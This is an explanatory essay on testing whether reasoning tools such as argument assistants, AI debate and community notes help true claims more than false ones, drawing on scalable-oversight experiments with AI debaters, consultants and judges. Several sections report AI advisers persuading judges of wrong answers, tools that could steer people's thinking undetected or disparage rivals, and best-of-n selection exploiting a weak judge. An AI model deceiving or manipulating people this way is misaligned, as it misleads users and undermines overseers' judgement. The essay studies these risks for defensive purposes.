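# How to test whether a reasoning tool helps true claims more than false ones

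## What it means for a reasoning tool to favour true claims

A reasoning tool is software that produces, checks, sorts or presents arguments and evidence to help people judge claims. Examples include fact-checkers, argument assistants for writers, systems in which two AI models debate before a judge, and the context notes that some social networks attach to posts. Their builders hope these tools will help true claims more than false ones. But AI can also have the opposite effect, and Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that advances in AI endanger people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs. The same program could often favour either true or false claims, depending on who uses it and for what.

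Suppose a factory's discharge kills fish downstream. Two people write about it for the local newspaper, both using the same argument assistant, a program that searches for sources, marks unsupported sentences and suggests replies to objections. One writer wants readers to know about the discharge. The other works for the factory, knows the cause, and wants readers to blame a heatwave. The assistant marks an overstated measurement in the honest writer's draft, which the writer corrects, and finds a laboratory report the writer had missed. It also marks an invented water temperature in the dishonest writer's draft. That writer replaces it with a sound study, found by the assistant, of fish that died of heat in a different river. Every sentence in the second article is now true, but the article misleads readers more effectively than before. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading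 people with true statements.

The assistant removed an error from each article and made both more convincing. Whether it favoured true claims depends on how much more convincing each article became, which we can't determine from a list of the assistant's features.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017). Alexander was answering two writers who had lost hope of persuading people with facts. The journalist Tim Harford wanted to reach the public with compelling stories and documentaries, and Nathan Robinson, writing from the political left, wanted more rhetoric and emotional appeal. Alexander objected that the other side can use these methods too. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer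 came from asbestos. Alexander called such methods symmetric weapons because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. A side that relies on them should expect to win by luck, about half the time.

On this account, logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, stronger in the hands of people who are right, because "when done right, it can only prove things that are true". Dan, a reader from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, later extended the distinction from weapons to tools in general. For Dan, an asymmetric tool helps a person get more done when getting more done is a good idea.

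Alexander's essay does not support sorting software by type alone, with fact-checkers and debate systems on the good side and copywriting programs on the other. The claim about debate applies to ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and Alexander grants that such conditions may never occur. For a debate to have a chance of being productive, the essay requires at least that two people take part by choice, respect each other, stick to one subject and have no audience to play to. A program with "debate" in its name may meet none of these standards. Valid logic also guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The factory's writer reasons validly enough from a true study, but deceives readers by choosing which study they see.

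The symmetric half of Alexander's scheme is just as much a conjecture. He assumes, without measuring it, that good documentary-makers would be equally convincing whatever the facts, but the health agency might find footage more easily.

True claims can also do better for reasons unrelated to the tool. Alexander notes that antifascists could probably beat fascists in a fight because they outnumber them, but that they have those numbers because people had already rejected fascism on its merits, not because of anything about fighting. Similarly, giving everyone in a mostly honest town a megaphone would spread mostly true claims, and a builder who looked only at the results might mistakenly credit the megaphone.

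A reasoning tool may also favour false claims. Alexander raised this possibility in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), after reading *The Secret of Our Success*, a book on cultural evolution. The book describes customs that serve people well even though nobody who follows them can explain why. In an open argument, such a custom may lose to a neat but mistaken objection. If such subjects exist, a tool that makes debate about them more rigorous would do harm. "Asymmetric" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about a particular tool, with particular users, on a particular kind of question. Even parts of the same product can differ. An assistant's citation checker might favour true claims while its prose polisher helps true and false claims equally.

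### Differential balance

To test the hypothesis, a builder needs to estimate the tool's differential balance, which is how much it helps true claims gain belief minus how much it helps false claims gain belief. This takes four measurements. The numbers below are invented, and each is the average probability readers give to claims of that kind.

| | Tool absent | Tool present | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
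| True claims | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| False claims | 40% | 47% | +7 points |

The tool raised belief in true claims by 12 points and in false claims by 7, so its differential balance is +5. Write T for belief in true claims and F for belief in false ones, with 1 for "tool present" and 0 for "tool absent":

balance = (T₁ − T₀) − (F₁ − F₀) = (T₁ − F₁) − (T₀ − F₀)

The measure is a difference between two differences. Its two forms give the same number, one calculated along the rows and the other down the columns. In the second form, true claims lead false ones by 25 points with the tool and by 20 without it, so the tool adds 5 points to that lead.

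Leaving out any cell gives a wrong answer. A builder who tests only true claims sees a gain of 12 and misses how much the tool also helps false claims. A builder who tests only with the tool switched on sees true claims lead by 25 points, but most of that lead exists without the tool. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, proposes a similar measure called "asymmetric persuasion", which compares how capable an AI is of persuading people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything. That measure describes the AI, so to learn what a tool adds, one also needs the column without it. In that column, people should have whatever they would otherwise use, which today is often an ordinary chatbot.

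The single number hides some things. A tool that makes readers warier of everything might cut belief in true claims from 60% to 55% and in false ones from 40% to 25%. Its balance is +10, better than the tool in the table, though it has left people believing fewer true things. (Researchers separate discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false, from response bias, a general lean towards believing or doubting, for this reason.)

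The balance also depends on the scale. If a tool moves true claims from 80% to 90% and false claims from 20% to 32%, the gains are 10 and 12 percentage points, and the balance is −2. Many statisticians would instead use log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, because equal steps on that scale correspond to equal weights of evidence. In log-odds the gains are about 0.81 and 0.63, so the balance is positive. A builder should choose the scale before seeing the results, using percentage points to measure how many readers end up believing something and log-odds to measure how strongly the tool pushes.

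Finally, the balance is an average per claim, so it doesn't measure how many true and false claims people bring. If liars start using the tool in the table and bring two false claims for every true one, it adds 14 points of belief in false claims for every 12 points of belief in true ones, even though its balance is still +5.

### Three places where a tool can act

The meaning of "tool present" depends on whether the tool acts on the person arguing, the person judging, or the channel between them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes possible products for each case.

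For people making arguments, a "write mode" works like a spell-checker for reasoning. It warns an author about ambiguous phrasing, hedges that change a sentence's meaning, and claims that readers are likely to misread. A related button checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. An honest author uses the warnings to fix the argument, but a dishonest one can use them to learn which faults a careful reader would catch.

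The same detection software can help people judge arguments as they read. It highlights loaded language, selective quotation or a misrepresented source, with a one-line explanation. Another product would show a speaker's track record by collecting their past statements and checking the facts against primary sources and the predictions against events. The arguer does not control the tools when readers use them this way. But Forethought has one system for both writers and readers, so a deceiver could keep revising a text in write mode until the reader's version no longer marked anything.

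Ranking and labelling systems act on the channel. On the social network X, users write community notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought would extend this to the whole web, with AI models writing the notes and classifiers predicting which ones readers will accept, so that notes go up before a false claim has spread. A channel tool's output, including its mistakes, reaches people who never asked for it. The tool also relies on a proxy for truth. Broad agreement that a note is helpful is evidence that the note is right, but a true note can fail to win that agreement if it is unwelcome.

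Cost affects whether writers or readers get the tool first. At late-2025 prices, Forethought estimated that a high-quality note on a post would cost one to ten cents, which is very little if thousands of people read it. Highlighting everything that one person reads in an hour would take about three million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. A writer or platform pays once for a text that many people read, while readers who want their own protection pay for every page. Unless prices fall a long way, writers, including those who lie, are therefore likely to get the tool before readers do.

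Where a tool acts determines who must take part in the experiment. Testing a write mode requires writers, some with honest aims and some with dishonest ones, and readers who see only the finished texts. Testing highlights mainly requires readers. Testing a labelling system requires something like a population, because the system partly affects what people come across at all.

### Ground truth

To fill in the left-hand column of the table, which sorts claims into true and false, testers need ground truth. Ground truth is the correct answer to a test question, known to the testers independently of the tool. Without it, they can't tell the two rows apart, so they can't tell whether the balance favours true claims or false ones.

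If testers label a fraction *e* of their claims wrongly, at random and equally often in both directions, each row contains some claims that belong in the other, and the measured balance is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. A true balance of +5 is measured as +4 when one label in ten is wrong, +2 when three in ten are wrong, and 0 when five in ten are wrong. This is tolerable because the sign stays correct as long as the testers do better than chance. But real errors are seldom random. Testers mislabel falsehoods that sound right, and those are the claims a persuasive tool can strengthen most. A tool that strengthens plausible falsehoods would then be credited with helping true claims.

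Testers therefore prefer questions with firm answers, such as arithmetic problems or questions about a text that only they have read in full. But people mostly need a reasoning tool for open questions about disputed policy, new science and the causes of recent events. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tested debate and similar procedures on grade-school mathematics problems, and they concede that a procedure may do well in such experiments only because the subject has known answers.

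One way to narrow the gap is to use questions that are open now but will be settled soon. Forethought's 2024 essay suggests using forecasts about the next one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument and which ways of working with an AI lead people to accurate forecasts, then applying the lessons to longer-range questions that nobody can score in time. The essay adds that the lessons should be understandable to humans, such as "arguments from analogy tend to fail here", because there is no reason to expect an opaque recipe to carry over. AI models can be tested without the wait by training them only on old data and having them predict events that have since happened. People can't forget what they already know about those events, so a test of whether a tool helps people has to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes.

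Another way to test a tool is to look for signs of bad reasoning instead of wrong answers. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a project by fellows of an Anthropic safety programme, identified seven aspects of behaviour relevant to whether a model seeks the truth, and found promising measures for six. Improvement on one aspect carried over very little to the others, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest. The researchers still had to check the measures against human judgement or known outcomes.

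Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) gives the fullest account of what goes wrong when ground truth is missing. It starts by observing that AI does a growing share of the work of building software, including reasoning tools. This goes well where success is easy to check, which Forethought says is part of why coding agents are so good. Forecasting also has a clear score, but conceptual work doesn't, because it is hard to tell whether a clarification makes an idea clearer or only satisfies the reader. Most tools can become fairly useful without solving this problem, by relying on the generally sensible judgement of the underlying models. The problem becomes serious when developers push for excellence, because they then optimise hard for whatever signal they have. If that signal is people's approval, they may get a tool that is merely persuasive. Forethought calls the result epistemic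 misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways people don't notice.

Human judges can supply the missing signal, but they become disproportionately expensive as the rest of development gets cheaper. AI judges are cheap, but someone has to make sure that the first judge's errors shrink from one round to the next rather than compound.

The second danger in the account is trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. An early tool can therefore keep a standing it doesn't deserve, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. Someone with an agenda might build such a tool on purpose, though Forethought thinks a mediocre product with ordinary commercial incentives is more likely. Forethought still favours getting some tools into use early, because some tool will have the first-mover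 advantage anyway. It wants methods that outsiders can audit, to help keep the leading tool trustworthy.

According to the account, building a good misinformation tracker today takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible people tend to have more of. Once AI does the building, the main constraint is computing power, which anyone can buy. This bears directly on Alexander's distinction, because honest builders would then lose some of their advantage, whatever the tool's design. The whole argument rests on incentives, without a measured case of either danger, and Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solutions. Undetected steering is also inherently hard to document. Still, the argument gives builders a reason to distrust good results on easy questions, and to distrust users' satisfaction even more.

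### Five views on what to test

Proposals for estimating the balance before release, or soon after it, fall into five groups.

- Run the tool on matched claims, true and false ones alike in topic, difficulty and initial plausibility. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue for a version of this, the agent score difference, which compares what an arguer earns for defending the true answer and the false one.
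- Give the tool to motivated deceivers, people or AI models with a reason to make others believe something false. Forethought's 2024 essay wants a red team to make AI advice as subtly misleading as it can, to see whether the people who receive the advice notice.
- Measure users' discernment, as psychologists who study misinformation do. The same essay proposes checking whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related ones.
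- Study how adversaries adapt once they know how the tool works, a habit of mind from computer security. Forethought's *Design Sketches* raises the point about track records, which speakers could improve by deleting old statements or saying only dull things.
- Watch real use, because a laboratory leaves out too much. Forethought's 2026 article makes part of this case when it recommends releasing early versions for the feedback they bring.

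A builder with enough money could do all five. People who favour one over another disagree about two underlying questions. The first is whether a true claim persuades better than a false one when equally able people argue for each. If it does, a tool that makes everyone argue better may favour truth without any special design. Otherwise, the builder has to design the tool to favour truth and show that it still does so against a capable liar. The second question is which tests, if any, predict what a tool will do after release, when nobody has matched the claims and users have their own aims.

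## Running the tool on matched true and false claims

A single experiment with pairs of matched claims can fill all four cells of the differential-balance table. The same people argue for both true and false claims, with and without the tool, and the testers count how often readers are convinced. If the claims in each pair differ in little except truth, truth is the most likely reason for any difference in how much the tool helps true and false claims.

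Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the best case for this kind of test. They study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their experiments, a strong AI model, the agent, argues for an answer to a weaker judge. The same reasoning applies when the agent is a writer with an argument assistant and the judge is a newspaper reader.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

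Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to scoring a procedure by the judge's accuracy, meaning how often the judge ends up with the right answer, as earlier experiments on AI debate did. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks whichever answer it likes and the judge believes it completely. Current models mostly choose the truth when nobody tells them otherwise. On school arithmetic, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score better than any procedure in which a weak judge does some thinking, even though an agent that wanted to deceive the OpenTrust judge would succeed every time.

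Suppose a builder lets mostly honest volunteers write what they like with an argument assistant, then scores their readers' accuracy. This test can credit the assistant for the volunteers' honesty. A megaphone in a mostly honest town could also make listeners more accurate, even though it amplifies true and false claims equally.

Accuracy also lacks a fair baseline. A judge alone has less information than one who has heard from a knowledgeable agent, so almost any procedure that passes information along looks like an improvement. Earlier researchers tried to solve this by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer chosen by coin toss. But if judges are more accurate with debate, that may only mean that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

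### The agent score difference

The agent score difference (ASD) avoids both problems by comparing the agent's success on the two sides:

ASD = log p(true side) − log p(false side)

Here p(true side) is the probability the judge gives the correct answer after the agent argues for it, and p(false side) is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after the agent argues for it. A score of zero means lying works as well as honesty. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer the agent argues for, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

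The two probabilities don't have to sum to one, because they come from separate runs. For example, in one run the agent argues that the answer is 42, and the judge gives 42 a probability of 80%. In the other run the agent argues for 36, and a judge who never heard the case for 42 gives 36 a probability of 60%. The probabilities do sum to one in a debate where two identical debaters speak at the same time, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we call "the agent". In that case, the ASD becomes another way of measuring accuracy.

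Suppose that, without a tool, readers believe honest arguers 60% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time. A builder tests two tools, with these invented results:

| | Belief in true side | Belief in false side | Gap | ASD (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 0.18 |
| Tool A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.29 |
| Tool B | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 0.07 |

Both tools make everyone more persuasive, but only A shifts the balance toward honest arguers. Tool B adds 15 points for honest arguers and 20 for dishonest ones. The ASD is still positive with B switched on, but the relevant measure is the change in ASD, which is +0.11 for A and −0.11 for B.

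Logarithms of probabilities respond to ratios, so the ASD can miss a change in the gap between the two sides. If a third tool raised belief in the true side from 60% to 90% and in the false side from 50% to 75%, it would multiply both by 1.5, and the ASD would stay at 0.18. The gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 15, and on the log-odds scale it would more than double. Logarithms also become infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, in their experiment. Their Brier version of the ASD simplifies to twice the gap, 2 × (p(true side) − p(false side)), which is easy to convert to percentage points.

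The experiment was small, with 100 word problems from a set of grade-school mathematics questions and one judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had no calculator. The agents were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Besides debate and consultancy, the researchers tried a judge working alone and a procedure they call propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one side and can't reply.

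| Procedure | ASD (Brier version) | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Consultancy did far worse than having no adviser. It differs from propaganda only in that the judge can question the adviser, and the adviser used its replies to persuade the judge of wrong answers. This should worry builders, since most AI assistants are chatbots that people question in this way. Debate did better whether the debaters took two turns or four, and whether they spoke at the same time or in sequence. More persuasive debaters also produced a larger ASD, while consultancy showed no clear trend.

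The judge's accuracy fell too far under consultancy for the choice of questions to explain it, though a stronger judge might have resisted the consultant. Debate beat the judge alone by less than 10 points. That result comes from 100 easy problems and one weak AI judge, and the researchers call the experiment demonstrative. All the models date from 2024.

### Setting up the test

Testers first need plausible false claims. For the arithmetic problems, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had Claude brainstorm ways of misunderstanding each question, draft at least three wrong solutions, and check them for giveaways such as a skipped step or an impossible answer. Because some agents had calculators, the errors had to be misunderstandings, such as subtracting instead of adding, rather than miscalculations.

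Testers then run a pretest in which people like the eventual readers rate the claims without seeing any arguments. The testers keep pairs with similar ratings and drop claims that nearly everyone gets right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) pretested their 30 questions this way on 90 students for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Testers should match claims on what readers think before the argument begins, but leave arguers free to use whatever evidence they can find. If testers also give each side equally good evidence, they remove the main reason a true claim should win. In the factory example, laboratory reports support the true account of the fish deaths, and no comparable reports support the false one. A tool that searches for sources may favour true claims because it finds evidence like this.

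The tester should then assign each arguer a side at random. If arguers choose their own side, the better ones may prefer the truth, and their skill will be mistaken for an effect of the tool. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of this design, with 1,242 people. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each. Some chatted with a human persuader, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some worked alone. For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

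Readers must not know which side they are reading. In this quiz, only the persuaders saw the result of the draw. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. Complete blinding isn't always possible, because a reader can see whether a page has highlights on it. But testers can still hide which claims are true, and they can hide the condition from anyone who rates the arguments afterwards.

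The quiz also shows why the comparison arm matters. People went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, who were paid for success, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. Replacing a human with Claude therefore added 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, and the ASD fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Much like tool B, Claude was more persuasive on both sides but had the worse balance. Its results alone would not have shown this, because people still went along with it more often when it argued for the right answer.

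Finally, testers have to decide how to treat conversations in which the arguer gives up. Jones and colleagues found that AI models abandoned their position partway through 8.0% of conversations on the false side, but only one of 1,467 on the true side. Keeping these conversations in the results may make the tool seem to favour truth more than it would if a persistent liar used it. But deleting them may remove the falsehoods that are hardest to defend, which are part of what the test should measure. It is therefore sensible to publish the balance both with and without these conversations.

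### How many people it takes

This test needs more people than most builders would guess. Suppose each reader says only whether they believe a claim, and around 65% do. The variance of one answer is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and that of an average of *n* answers is 0.2275/*n*. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it (1.96 for the false-alarm threshold plus 0.84 for the power).

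To detect a 5-point gap between true and false claims, testers compare two groups, whose variances add:

*n* = 2.8² × 2 × 0.2275 / 0.05² ≈ 1,430 people per group

This only establishes that readers believe true claims more often when the tool is on. To learn whether the tool changed the gap by 5 points, testers need all four cells, and now four variances add:

*n* = 2.8² × 4 × 0.2275 / 0.05² ≈ 2,850 people per cell

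That comes to about 11,400 people, four times as many as for the simple gap. Larger effects take far fewer people to detect. Tool A's 10-point improvement would take about 710 people per cell. With 50 people per cell, the margin of error on the balance is about 26 points in either direction, so the builder would learn almost nothing from a finding of "no significant difference".

Published experiments usually plan for larger effects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and each participant judged one pair. They calculated that 20 people in each of ten cells would be enough to detect a "medium" effect. By the usual convention, a medium difference between two groups is half a standard deviation, which is about 24 percentage points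 at belief rates near 65%. They recruited 507 people and found that reading an AI debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser did not. Their sample was large enough for an effect of that size, but a builder deciding whether an update made a tool slightly worse would need many more people.

The test needs fewer readers if each one judges several claims. If each reader judges ten claims, and one reader's answers correlate at 0.1, then ten answers give about as much information as five from separate people, and the number of readers needed per cell falls from 2,850 to about 540. Asking readers how strongly they believe each claim before and after they see the argument also removes some of the noise.

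Extra readers can't make up for a shortage of claims, though. If a tool's effect varies from one pair of claims to the next with a standard deviation of 15 points, then with 30 pairs the margin of error on the average is at least 5 points either way, however many readers take part. With 200 pairs it can fall to about 2 points. A builder with a fixed budget should usually write more claims before recruiting more readers.

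### Judges with strong prior beliefs

People seldom come to a disputed subject with an open mind, and arithmetic problems can't show how a tool works on people who already have opinions about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19. From 650 people surveyed, they chose as judges 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

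The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. An AI model and then the researchers screened the collection for claims that were realistic, would be plausible if false, and would not go out of date. Each claim also had to be one that reliable sources could settle and that people might judge differently depending on their prior beliefs, and its style could not reveal whether it was true. This left 121 claims.

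Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. In a debate session, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either. In a consultancy session, one copy argued for an assigned side and answered the judge's questions. In both formats, the AI could cite sources, and the judge assessed the claim again at the end. The team collected 448 sessions of each kind.

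Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Under consultancy it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%, which makes it look as though the adviser had little influence. But the researchers also broke the consultancy sessions down by which side the adviser was on, and those figures fill all four cells of the balance table, with each judge's first answer serving as the no-tool column:

| The adviser argued for | Judges holding that answer before | After | Change |
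|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer (218 sessions) | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 points |
| The wrong answer (230 sessions) | 39.1% | 62.6% | +23.5 points |

The adviser was very persuasive, and almost exactly as persuasive for falsehood as for truth, which makes it what Alexander's essay calls a symmetric weapon. Its differential balance was −1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few sessions. Many people moved in each direction, so overall accuracy barely changed. Under debate, the lead of correct answers over wrong ones grew from 26 points to 40. As on the arithmetic problems, debate did best, followed by the judge alone and then the single adviser, though here the adviser did only slightly worse than no adviser.

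The averages combine two groups of judges who responded differently to consultancy. Under debate, accuracy rose by about 7 points in both groups. Under consultancy, it fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance. How much a tool helps true claims relative to false ones can therefore differ between readers, and a builder who recruits judges from only one side of a dispute won't detect the difference.

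The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness because Rahman and colleagues did not assign people to the two formats at random. All 68 people did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, they had also had more practice. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than the full group's, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may well have been better at weighing arguments. The breakdown of the consultancy sessions doesn't have this problem, because it compares sessions within one format, but it lacks a group that reconsidered their answers without AI.

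The study also tried AI judges, which would make large samples easy to get if they could stand in for people. GPT-4o with no special instructions judged debates about as accurately as the human participants, at 69.8%. When the researchers gave it those participants' demographic details and opinions, it reached 78.5%. But on any given claim, AI judges agreed with the human they were standing in for only 52% to 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Similar overall accuracy doesn't mean that the same arguments fool both. Carro and colleagues found a wider split in 2026. The debates that helped their human judges raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, from 72% to 48%. AI judges are useful for discarding bad designs early, but the final estimate needs human judges.

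Rahman and colleagues also ran AI judges on claims about the climate to see whether the COVID-19 results held for another subject. A correct adviser again improved the judges' accuracy and a wrong one greatly reduced it, while accuracy was steadier with debate. However, this set had 146 true claims and only 37 false ones. A judge who called every claim true would have scored 80%, so accuracy on such a set partly reflects how readily a judge believes claims.

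### Whether simulated liars flatter the tool

In nearly all these experiments, an AI model is instructed to argue for the false claims. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark works only because existing models argue truthfully or untruthfully on request, and that every result assumes they do so reasonably well. If the models lie badly, false claims will do worse in the test than in real use, and the tool will look better than it is.

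Models seem to disbelieve the falsehoods they produce on request. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), two models gave false answers as instructed. When each saw its own answers in a fresh context, without the instruction, it put the chance that they were right at about 5%. So a model arguing the false side in these tests isn't just making an honest mistake. The more troubling possibility is that models may argue less well for claims they disbelieve.

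Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, five times each, and then asked them again in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other, taking both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they defended their own answers, and the same was true when a single model advised the judge.

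If this carries over to factual questions, the test will overstate how much the tool favors true claims, because models mostly believe true things and the arguer on the true side therefore usually believes what it argues. Suppose that tool A is an AI arguer, and that its 60% success for false claims would have been 68% if it had lied wholeheartedly. The gap with the tool would then be 12 points instead of 20, and the improvement over no tool would shrink from 10 points to 2.

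The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, though. Across repeated simultaneous debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, and the researchers conclude that its own opinions substantially influenced its choices. If it shared most of the debaters' opinions, as models with similar training might, they would have won more often on the side they believed without arguing any better. It fits this explanation that GPT-5, when comparing individual arguments without knowing which model had written them or what that model believed, rated the ones that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

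An experiment by Jones and colleagues with human arguers gives some support for this. The arguers won 43% of the time when defending a false answer they believed, and 26% of the time when defending a false answer they didn't believe.

Comparing the tool arm with a no-tool arm partly corrects for writers who argue half-heartedly for claims they think are false. When the tool assists a writer, the same writers appear in both arms, so their weakness largely cancels out of the balance. When the tool does the arguing itself, the weakness affects only the tool arm and doesn't cancel. Testers can then include questions the model gets wrong, so that it sometimes defends a false claim that matches its own answer. If its success rate on the false side is much higher for those questions, the ordinary result overstated how much the tool favors true claims.

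### Whether matched claims resemble contested ones

The other main objection is that claims with known answers may be unlike the ones people argue about. The screening needed for a fair test makes this problem worse. Rahman and colleagues chose a controversial subject but used only claims that reliable sources could settle, which excluded the questions hardest to settle, such as whether the benefits of closing schools outweighed the harms. Their results show that a debate can help even when people hold strong opinions, but not what a tool does where experts themselves disagree.

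Forecasts, which Forethought suggested for this purpose, allow a closer match. Liu and colleagues included them among their quiz questions, along with trivia and illusions. If testers toss a coin to decide which of two possible outcomes each arguer defends, no arguer knows that their case is false, so none holds back for that reason. But nobody is knowingly lying either, so the test measures how the tool handles mistaken advocates rather than deceivers.

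Matching also fixes which false claims the tool will face, whereas a real deceiver can choose which ones to argue. Carro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that assigning statements to debaters measures a procedure's average performance, not its performance on the claims an adversary would pick. A tool with an average balance of +5 might have a balance of −30 on one claim in ten. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future work examine a procedure's worst scores.

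A builder can use the data from an ordinary matched test to find the pairs of claims on which the tool does worst, but has to allow for chance. With 30 readers per cell for each pair, the margin of error on a single pair is about 34 points, so the worst pair out of 100 will look very bad even if the tool treats them all alike. To check for this, the builder can test the worst ten or so again with new readers. Pairs that do badly twice probably reveal a real weakness, of the kind a deceiver would look for.

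## Giving the tool to people who are paid to deceive

In the fish example, the factory's writer can blame the heatwave, algae, or a farm upstream, try several versions of each story with the assistant's help, and publish the one that seems most convincing. Such a writer would throw away most of the false claims in a matched test, and the test may not include the best lie the tool makes possible. To find that lie, testers can hire people who are good at misleading others, give them the tool, and pay them for each reader they mislead.

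### Average case and worst case

Suppose the factory has ten false stories to choose from, and each would convince 40% of readers if the writer worked alone. With the assistant, nine of them convince only 35%, because it flags the invented figures they rely on. The tenth convinces 75%, because the assistant finds a sound study to support every sentence. The share of readers who believe the true story rises from 60% to 70%.

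| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True story | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Average false story | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| Best false story | 40% | 75% | +35 points |

The average balance is +11, which looks excellent. If the factory finds the tenth story, the balance is −25. The average is the better guide to what happens when people argue for false claims without choosing them strategically, as honestly mistaken people do. A liar with time to choose will get closer to the worst case:

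worst-case balance = (T₁ − T₀) − (max F₁ − max F₀)

Here max F is belief in the most convincing false story available, with the tool (1) or without it (0). The two stories need not be the same. If the tool raises belief in one lie from 10% to 38%, but the liar already had another that convinces 40%, the liar has gained nothing. Without subtracting the no-tool value, almost any product that liars can use would fail, including a word processor.

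A bad worst case doesn't settle whether to release the tool, either. In the example, one article by a successful deceiver cancels the gain from three and a half honest articles that each have as many readers. A builder whose users are nearly all honest might accept that.

A deceiver's persistence matters as much as their choices. If one draft in fifty is dangerously convincing, a tester who scores a single draft has a 2% chance of seeing one. A deceiver has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 50 drafts, and a 98% chance in 200.

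Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people fool AI systems and how to stop them, have repeatedly found that defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who know about the defence and adjust. The designers may have blocked only the attacks in the set. A reasoning tool that passes a test on a fixed list of false claims may have the same weakness.

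Selecting the most convincing answer can do damage even when nobody intends to deceive. In Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker AI model, the judge, scored how likely each was to be right. The researchers then calculated what would happen if Claude submitted only the highest-scoring of several solutions. On ten programming problems, going from one candidate to twenty raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of submitted solutions that were correct. When an AI critic commented on each solution before the judge scored it, accuracy no longer fell. On a set of abstract puzzles, picking the judge's favourite raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so this kind of selection is harmful only where the judge has errors to exploit.

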